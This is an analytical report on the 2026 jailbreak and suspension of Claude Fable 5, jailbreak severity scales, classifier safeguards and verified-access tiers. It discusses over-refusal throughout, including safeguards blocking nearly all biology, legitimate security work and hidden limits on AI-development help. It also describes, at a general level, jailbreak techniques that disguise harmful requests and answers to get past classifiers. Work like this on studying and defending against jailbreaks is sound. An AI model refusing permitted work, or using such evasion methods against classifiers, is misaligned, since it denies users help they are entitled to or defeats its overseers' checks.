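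Monitoring also has limits. Developers have to watch an enormous amount of activity and are reluctant to shut out legitimate customers, according to The Indian Express. Banned operators can also return quickly, as happened with the virology platform. But the investigation gave Anthropic information that it could share with the other AI companies affected. If they act on it, an attacker banned by one company may find it harder to move to another's hosted model, although the attacker could still switch to a downloaded one.

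## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how much one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 mattered. Anthropic withdrew the model after it had been on sale for three days.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with what it called the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, says Jassy's phone call triggered what followed. A source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* said Jassy was not the only technology leader to raise concerns that week.

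Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive goods or technology, and US rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export. The directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell Americans from foreigners. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

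The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint about the company's response. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was suddenly given 90 minutes to remove the model, and that nobody had told it beforehand of a national security threat.

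Both accounts may be partly true. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials first contacted Dario Amodei, its chief executive, around noon and that he joined the talks about an hour and a quarter later. He and the officials would then have had little more than four hours before the directive arrived, enough time for several calls and a short final deadline.

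Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A more recent dispute concerned Mythos, the less guarded model. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it, then learned that about 50 more already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Two officials said the administration had begun to consider export controls then. A person close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had not withheld the South Korean company's name, and that the government first threatened controls on 12 June.

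The jailbreak was therefore one of several grievances. It may have given officials who already wanted to act their final reason to do so, and the public record does not show whether they would have imposed the controls because of the jailbreak alone.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

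Anthropic's main defence was that this help was available elsewhere. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If Anthropic is right, the controls did little to keep this kind of help from foreign attackers, since no American order can stop them from using a Chinese model.

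The comparison is limited evidence because Anthropic ran it on its own product and gave no success rates. Those rates matter because a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts is much less useful than one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not everything their technique might have unblocked. Fable 5 has the same trained parameters as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Officials had good reason to ask whether a variation of the technique would bring out those abilities.

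Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of them, but it published this on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks. On 12 June officials had to choose whether to leave the model on sale during such a review or suspend it first. They could probably have had the same prompts tried on other models within hours to learn whether the known results were unusual. Finding out what else the technique could make the model do would have taken longer.

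Financial Express also relayed a report that the government suspected a group linked to China of already using the same jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence supported this, and Anthropic said officials had never mentioned it. Such use would have made a repair more urgent but would not have made the vulnerabilities harder to find with other models.

Anthropic also argued that if withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Expert testing supports this. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. It took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, which faced no export controls.

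However, the government could have had a narrower rule in mind, under which a jailbreak justifies a suspension only if the model would be exceptionally dangerous without its safeguards. That rule would not have applied to most models on sale in June, or to GPT-5.5 if officials judged it less dangerous than Mythos 5. It would still affect more developers each year, as more of them build models that dangerous. Officials never published a rule of either kind, and their letter to Anthropic gave no details of the national security concern.

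Some supporters of export controls on AI found the order hard to understand. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out", because it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research.

Amazon's role makes the case harder to interpret. It has more than $8 billion invested in Anthropic, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, and hosts Claude on its cloud service, but it also sells competing AI models. The suspension threatened its investment and interrupted a service it sold, but could also have sent customers to its other models. Because these interests conflict, they are poor evidence of a motive. Politico's source said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon told Fortune that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Anthropic confirmed that the bypass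 worked, whatever Amazon's motive was.

### Why blocking harmless requests creates minor jailbreaks

Anthropic called the finding a borderline case for Fable 5's safeguards because of the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks.

As a simplified example of such a margin, suppose that a classifier gives every cybersecurity request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks those that reach a threshold. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. With the threshold at 60, the classifier misses 10 harmful requests and blocks 200 harmless ones. With the threshold at 30, it misses only one harmful request but blocks 1,500 harmless ones. The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but frustrates users by blocking 1,300 more harmless ones.

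The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose that a disguise lowers the score of any request by 25 points:

| Request | Original score | Disguised score | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a common flaw | 40 | 15 | allowed even without the disguise | disguise succeeds |
| Write an exploit | 75 | 50 | disguise succeeds | blocked |
| Write ransomware | 95 | 70 | blocked | blocked |

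With the lower threshold, the disguise no longer works for the exploit. It still works for the search for a common flaw, but the higher threshold would have allowed that search even without a disguise. Anthropic would class this as a minor jailbreak. Real disguises lower some scores more than others, and one that made ransomware look as innocent as debugging would get past any threshold that allows debugging.

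The more harmless behaviour a developer blocks as a safety margin, the more ways there are to produce something that counts as a jailbreak. If a rival allows its model to search for common flaws, finding such a flaw does not count as a jailbreak of that model. A government that counts jailbreaks without considering how serious they are would therefore penalise the more cautious company.

Whether the Amazon finding was a minor jailbreak depends on which part of it one considers. In the list of blocked uses it published after the model's return, Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find as low-risk dual use, which largely overlaps with the safety margin. It classes developing exploits as high-risk dual use and says it blocks their automatic generation. The exploit demonstration therefore seems to have gone beyond the margin into behaviour that the classifiers were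 meant to stop. "Routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a generous description of code that exploits a flaw, although Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak does include some ambiguous behaviour.

### The terms of return

While the controls were in force, an official told reporters that to end them, Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen Fable 5's protections against jailbreaks, according to The Spokesman-Review.

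On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. These officials seem to have found restricted access easier to trust than classifiers.

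For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, not to variations on it or unrelated methods. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the original safeguards too, the government's testers did not regard the jailbreak as a sign of general weakness.

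The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier added to fix the jailbreak blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and that users had already complained at the first launch that the model was too restrictive.

It is less clear how much the new classifier improves security. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. A user who repeats Amazon's prompts may therefore still get the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. By Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, the classifier prevents little immediate harm. It is mainly useful for blocking a method that someone might have extended to abilities only Mythos-level models have, and for reassuring the government.

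Anthropic also made commitments that go beyond this jailbreak. It promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before release, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also assign staff and computing power to joint research and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of this continues earlier cooperation, including nearly two years of testing before releases, so the suspension did not prompt all of it.

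Anthropic also changed how it learns of jailbreaks. It set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws. Gleave had called for reliable channels of this kind. They make it more likely that the company hears of a jailbreak in time to fix it before officials have to decide what to do.

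### A common scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic called this one narrow, but the word had no fixed definition that officials could use to check the claim. When the model returned, Anthropic proposed a common severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks in July. It rates a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the sum understates the danger, for example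 when the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0.

The Frontier Model Forum took up the idea and published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft and described it as a rough counterpart to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

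The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The four scores together produce a rating from low to critical. The last column of the table applies the scale to the Amazon finding. Those scores are an unofficial illustration based on the public facts, not a rating by the Forum, Anthropic or Amazon.

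| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards | 0 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 1 |
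| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

Capability gain gets a 0 because Anthropic reproduced every result with weaker models. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so its scope is above 0, but finding flaws and exploiting one of them are closely related tasks. The other two scores are guesses, and a 2 would be defensible for either. Amazon's researchers needed a series of prompts, which suggests that the technique took some skill, and they found it within two days of the public release, which suggests that the search did not take very much effort.

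This uncertainty doesn't affect the result much, because the Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other factors. With no gain, the jailbreak belongs at the bottom of the scale however easy it is to find or use, and it would be level 0 under Anthropic's draft. The Forum stresses that a level 0 jailbreak is not necessarily harmless, but says a developer should deal with it through its usual policies and security procedures. An emergency withdrawal would be hard to justify on that rating.

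But the rating is only as reliable as the evidence for the first score. If the same prompts had led Fable 5 to flaws that no other available model could find, capability gain might have been 2 or 3, and the jailbreak would have deserved a much faster response. Officials did not yet have the evidence to rule this out. With a common scale, both sides would have known which question to answer first and might have spent less time arguing over the word "narrow", but they still could not have answered that question within an afternoon.

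The score may also depend on who applies the scale. A developer with a product on sale has reason to prefer a low score, while an outside tester who wants credit for a discovery has reason to prefer a high one. The definitions limit such disagreements, but people can still dispute what "existing tools" can do. That baseline moves as other models improve, so a rating also needs a date, as FAR.AI's prices do.

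### What the suspension cost, and what safeguards were worth

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 despite its strong safeguards. A few weeks later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported no universal jailbreak for two models, one of which was Fable 5. Less robust models stayed on sale throughout the suspension. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, so a business that needed continuous service would have done better with an older Claude model or a rival's model.

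Anthropic's marketing may have made things worse. The company had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, then sold Fable 5, which had the same abilities, by advertising its safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company which describes its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Advertising safeguards this way also shows officials how much depends on them, so even a minor failure attracts attention. Competitors can also exploit a suspension. According to AI Central, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within a day of the suspension and presented the ban as evidence that foreign customers could not rely on American models.

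Yet weaker safeguards would hardly have served Anthropic better. It had been unwilling to offer Mythos to the general public, and it accepted the wide safety margin so that it could sell the model's other abilities widely. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released Fable 5, and bringing it back later depended partly on improving them. In both cases the safeguards were valuable to the company as a condition of selling the model, rather than as a feature that wins customers from a rival.

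Verifying users' nationality might have limited the damage more than better-known safeguards. With such checks, Anthropic could have complied with this order and kept serving Americans after 12 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need these checks. The checks would not make a model harder to jailbreak, and they would deter some honest users.

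The risk of another shutdown also matters to investors. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public that same month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove points out that this risk could hinder the share sale. Nobody can estimate the risk from one case, particularly one that combined a jailbreak, a dispute over access to Mythos and months of political hostility. WIRED reports that the White House has since asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to delay releases, so it is not only intervening with the company it had quarrelled with. However, asking a company to delay a launch is much milder than ordering it to withdraw a model that people already use.

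## What stronger safeguards achieve and what they cost

Fable 5's classifiers are based on a method called Constitutional Classifiers, which is unusually well documented. Anthropic's researchers published how many harmless requests the classifiers refused, how much computing power they used, and the results of attacks on them.

### How written rules become a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another language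 model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless requests written by contractors and train an input classifier and an output classifier on the collection.

This method addresses the "mismatched generalization" that Wei and colleagues described, because a program can generate examples of each forbidden topic in as many disguises as the developer will pay for. Protection generally improved as Sharma and colleagues added more training data and more kinds of disguise. The permitted categories help limit over-refusal, because a classifier trained only on harmful examples of chemistry might learn to block the whole subject.

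### The trade-off in the first system

The best-known results come from two versions of the system with very different drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that blocked requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part over two months. To succeed, they had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

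None of the participants' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the better results exploited the automated grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to include the expected terms. The scores therefore probably overstate how much useful information the prototype gave away.

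But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The cheaper version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant.

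Broader rules also lead to more refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Neither version combined the prototype's strength in testing with the chemical-weapons classifier's low refusal rate, although summaries of the work often quote the two results together.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a system guarded by the new classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. That total is a poor measure of the effort the jailbreak required, because it includes the time of everyone who failed, and the winning team needed at most a week.

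The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, the result fits AISI's experience that skilled people eventually succeed.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses weaknesses that further testing had exposed in an earlier pair of classifiers. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through innocent text. Others made the model disguise its answer so that the harm was clear only to someone who had also read the request. The old output classifier checked only the answer, so the researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that checks the request and the answer together.

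Running this larger classifier on every conversation took 50% more compute than the old system, so the researchers added a linear probe to screen conversations first. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations that the model already produces. In the researchers' example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. Its training averages the score over 16 tokens at a time so that one alarming word does not count as harm. When the score is high, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the conversation and the system combines the two scores. Because a high score from the probe leads to a closer look instead of a refusal, the developer can make the probe oversensitive.

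The probe and the separate classifier also made different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers did, so combining a probe with a classifier comes closer to the independent layers that defence in depth ideally needs.

| System | Topics blocked | Result of attacks | Refusals in real traffic | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Four kinds of weapon | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | High |
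| Cheaper version, January 2025 | Chemical weapons | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| Successor, January 2026 | Four kinds of weapon | One high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours | 0.05% | About 1% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests. However, Cunningham and colleagues also measured a last-generation system themselves, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic, against which the new system cut refusals by about a third. The saving in computing is much larger, because the new system adds only 3.5% as much computing as the last-generation system did.

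The improvement in protection is also uncertain, though the evidence favours the new system. The researchers define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, gets at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. If the new system were no better, testers would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

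Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. AISI's automated attack later got past Anthropic's latest classifier in most attempts. These classifiers make jailbreaking by hand much harder, but the best-equipped attackers can still get past them.

### How to measure over-refusal

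The most direct way to measure over-refusal is to run a classifier on real conversations and count the ones it would block. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording the classifier's decisions without acting on them. The count includes any harmful requests the classifier caught, so it slightly overstates the number of mistakes.

Researchers also use fixed collections of requests, such as WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These collections allow a fair comparison of how well classifiers protect against attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to block 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how many attacks got past each. Without a shared blocking rate, a developer could make almost any classifier look stronger by setting it to block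 more.

Even a low false-positive rate can block many harmless requests. Suppose that a service receives one million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and that its classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would block 500 harmless requests, and a rate of 1% would block 10,000. Even at the lower rate, 500 of the 595 blocked requests, or 84%, would be harmless. A single block is therefore weak evidence that a user means harm, and a developer that banned people after one block would mostly ban harmless users.

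The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If 10,000 of the million requests concern biology and all the mistakes fall on them, a rate of 0.05% blocks one biology request in 20, and a rate of 1% blocks all of them without affecting anyone else. Sharma and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern, in which refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry than for traffic in general.

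Developers can't be ranked by their published figures, because they count different things. Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of requests to Sonnet 4.5. Its early figure for Fable 5 is the share of sessions that ran without a fallback to another model, which was at least 95%. If a session had 20 requests and each had a 0.25% chance of being blocked, about 4.9% of sessions would include a block, so a developer could report either 0.25% or 4.9% for the same system.

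OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) gives a different measure, based on an internal set of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Most of the public has no legitimate reason to make such requests, so not all of the remaining 98.5% are over-refusals. But a tester hired by a company to attack its network loses help with nearly all of these requests.

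The evidence that other developers have the same problem is less precise. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers have encountered high refusal rates on leading models in general. A useful comparison would send the same harmless requests to each company's finished product, break down the results by profession, and report them beside the attack success rate.

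### Who bears the cost

Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists the most at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released the model with almost all biology requests blocked. It had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it could not yet distinguish dangerous work from ordinary research precisely enough. The two can look alike; for example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

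Anthropic could have held back Fable 5 until the classifier improved, but it says this would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Releasing it before then gave programmers and office workers the model sooner and gave Anthropic the revenue, while people with biology questions got answers from a weaker model. Opus 5 now answers the blocked requests, so users lose only the difference in quality between the two models. That loss is small for a question about a blood test but may be large for someone designing a molecule.

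In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but its post gives no attack success rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made jailbreaks easier.

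Fable 5 continued to redirect work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic does not count these cases as false positives, because its rules cover such work whoever is doing it. When the classifier redirects a vaccine researcher's request, the researcher loses legitimate help even though the classifier has made no error, so a more accurate classifier would not solve this problem.

Security researchers face the same difficulty. OpenAI admits that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Anthropic's safeguards had also affected programmers, especially after the company added a classifier to end the suspension. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced Fable 5's successor in September 2026, says programmers will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for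 software vulnerabilities. It still sends penetration testing and exploit writing to an Opus model.

Researchers who build AI models complained separately that, at launch, users could not see when Fable 5 was limiting its help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that after strong objections the company apologised and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. A hidden limit harms the user more than an open refusal, because someone who is not told that their answer is worse has no reason to look elsewhere.

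Anthropic's tests roughly measure how much usefulness the safeguards take away. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of this gap of about five points may be chance, but none of it comes from a difference in the underlying model. The safeguards probably reduce performance less on other work, such as office tasks, which rarely trigger a cybersecurity or biology classifier.

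The computing cost of safeguards has fallen sharply for developers. A company that spends $100 million a year on running a model would have paid $23.7 million for the classifiers of January 2025 and would pay about $1 million for their successors. Finding weaknesses is still expensive. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for tests of the prototype and $55,000 in prizes for the public challenge, but these sums are small compared with the salaries of the staff it moved to double its safeguards team before Fable 5's launch. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of GPU time to attack GPT-5.6, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. These expenses do not shrink when a developer has fewer customers, so they are a greater burden for small companies.

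### One model at two levels of access

A developer cannot tell who is asking from a request's wording, but it can verify the user instead. Anthropic and OpenAI both now sell a model with stronger safeguards to the public and one with weaker safeguards to approved users. This lets them keep wide safety margins for everyone else without losing the customers those margins would hinder most.

Anthropic's September terms set up two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gave security workers Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, with Mythos models to follow. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, offered Mythos 5.1 for professional research. At that time Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, so biologists elsewhere could not get the less guarded model even for legitimate work.

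OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities at launch to a small group of testers that included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). The company regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it has a strong commercial reason to find a version of the model that security teams can use. By late November 2026, OpenAI offered two levels of special access under the name Daybreak:

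| Access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Separate approval needed |

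Approval depends on identity checks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to help defenders, and buying access does not guarantee approval. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. A security company that wants to sell a service based on the less guarded model needs a further agreement through OpenAI's separate partner programme.

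Removing classifiers is not always enough to make a model useful for advanced security work. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still completed only 2.0% of advanced security requests, up from 1.5%, because its own refusal training still applied. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so Blue may help much more with routine defence. OpenAI introduced an even more capable specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November.

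Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models that don't refuse requests, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The complaint is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, and weakest for tasks that only the newest closed models can do.

Restricted access also makes approved users' accounts a target, because an attacker who steals one gets a capable model with fewer safeguards. The groups that used stolen keys to reach Claude show that this is practical. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Instead of blocked requests, legitimate users thus face applications, waiting and security procedures, which a large bank can absorb more easily than a freelance tester can.

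### What a rival could copy

Anthropic has published much of what a competitor needs to build similar safeguards. The papers explain how to turn rules into training data, how to train the probe and how to combine its score with a classifier's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning meeting. Anthropic also described another way to save computation on its Alignment Science Blog. This method reuses the model's own calculations and adds only about one layer's worth of work. Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system, but a competent team could probably work out substitutes.

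OpenAI already uses a design similar to Anthropic's, in which a fast filter identifies the topic of a conversation and a more expensive classifier examines conversations on sensitive topics. Both companies' layered systems are hard to jailbreak, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's model. The basic protection is therefore not specific to Anthropic, and because it now adds only about 1% to computing costs, the cost of running it gives rivals little reason to go without it.

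Precision is harder to copy than the design. A probe depends on one model's activations, so a developer has to train a new one for each model. The rules, the examples of attacks and the decisions about borderline requests also need work for every field. Even Anthropic, which had reached a refusal rate of 0.05% on Sonnet 4.5 by the beginning of 2026, launched Fable 5 that June with nearly all biology blocked and needed two more months to narrow the block. A competitor that followed the published method could probably get strong protection fairly soon, but it would at first block many more harmless requests than a developer that had already done this work.

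## Whether customers reward safeguards

A competitor will copy safeguards like Anthropic's only if it expects to gain from them. That gain would most obviously come from paying customers, but executives and investors disagree about whether customers care about safeguards.

### Two views of the market

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company succeeds commercially because it aims to build safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, he promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His promise to resist business pressure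 implies that customers do not always reward safety.

Michael Dempsey, a venture capital investor, takes the opposite view. "Safety lost the market", he wrote soon after the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, he argues that supporters of AI safety wrongly expected users, regulators and investors to value it. He says developers that put speed first captured the market, while "users actively revolted against overly preachy models", but he gives no sales figures. He does not think this outcome is permanent. He wants to turn safety "from a moral tax into a commercial moat" by building it into service contracts, the certification of business systems, and the rules on who pays when an autonomous system fails.

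Dubach (2026) tells investors in *Two Anthropics* that safety constrains Anthropic by slowing some products and reducing the number of customers it can serve. He thought it most likely that less constrained competitors would overtake Anthropic in ability. That had not happened by late October, when the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic again clearly had the best model on offer. Anthropic had also earned more in nine months than the $26 billion that Dubach cites as its forecast for all of 2026. Dubach could still be right that safety loses Anthropic some sales, since nobody knows how much it would have earned without its restrictions.

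Amodei and Dempsey are partly talking about different customers, so both could be right. Amodei means businesses that want a model to follow their instructions, while Dempsey's main example is users who dislike being refused or lectured. Neither argument depends on how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model, which is what FAR.AI and AISI measured.

### What business buyers mean by safety

A business that asks for a "safe" model may want one that resists misuse, keeps the business's data private or works reliably. Anthropic advertises Claude Enterprise, its version for large organisations, as meeting the "data retention, access, and audit policies that typically block adoption". That promise covers who can see a customer's data and who can check how employees use the system, but not how hard it would be for a stranger to get Claude to write ransomware.

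Analysts' descriptions of demand are often too vague to separate these meanings. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and business value as challenges for companies adopting AI. "Security" could mean protection against jailbreaks, or against stolen passwords or leaked documents.

The available survey figures mostly cover what businesses buy rather than why they buy it. inter.capital, a website for investors, cites a survey in which Claude handles between 42% and 54% of coding work in businesses, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's models. The site calls the survey independent but does not name it. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published matching figures in 2025. If these are the same figures, their source benefits when Anthropic looks successful.

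inter.capital also claims that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. It gives no survey figures for this, and the claim about defence is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's treatment of the company. A more useful survey would make buyers choose between offers that differ in price, ability and robustness.

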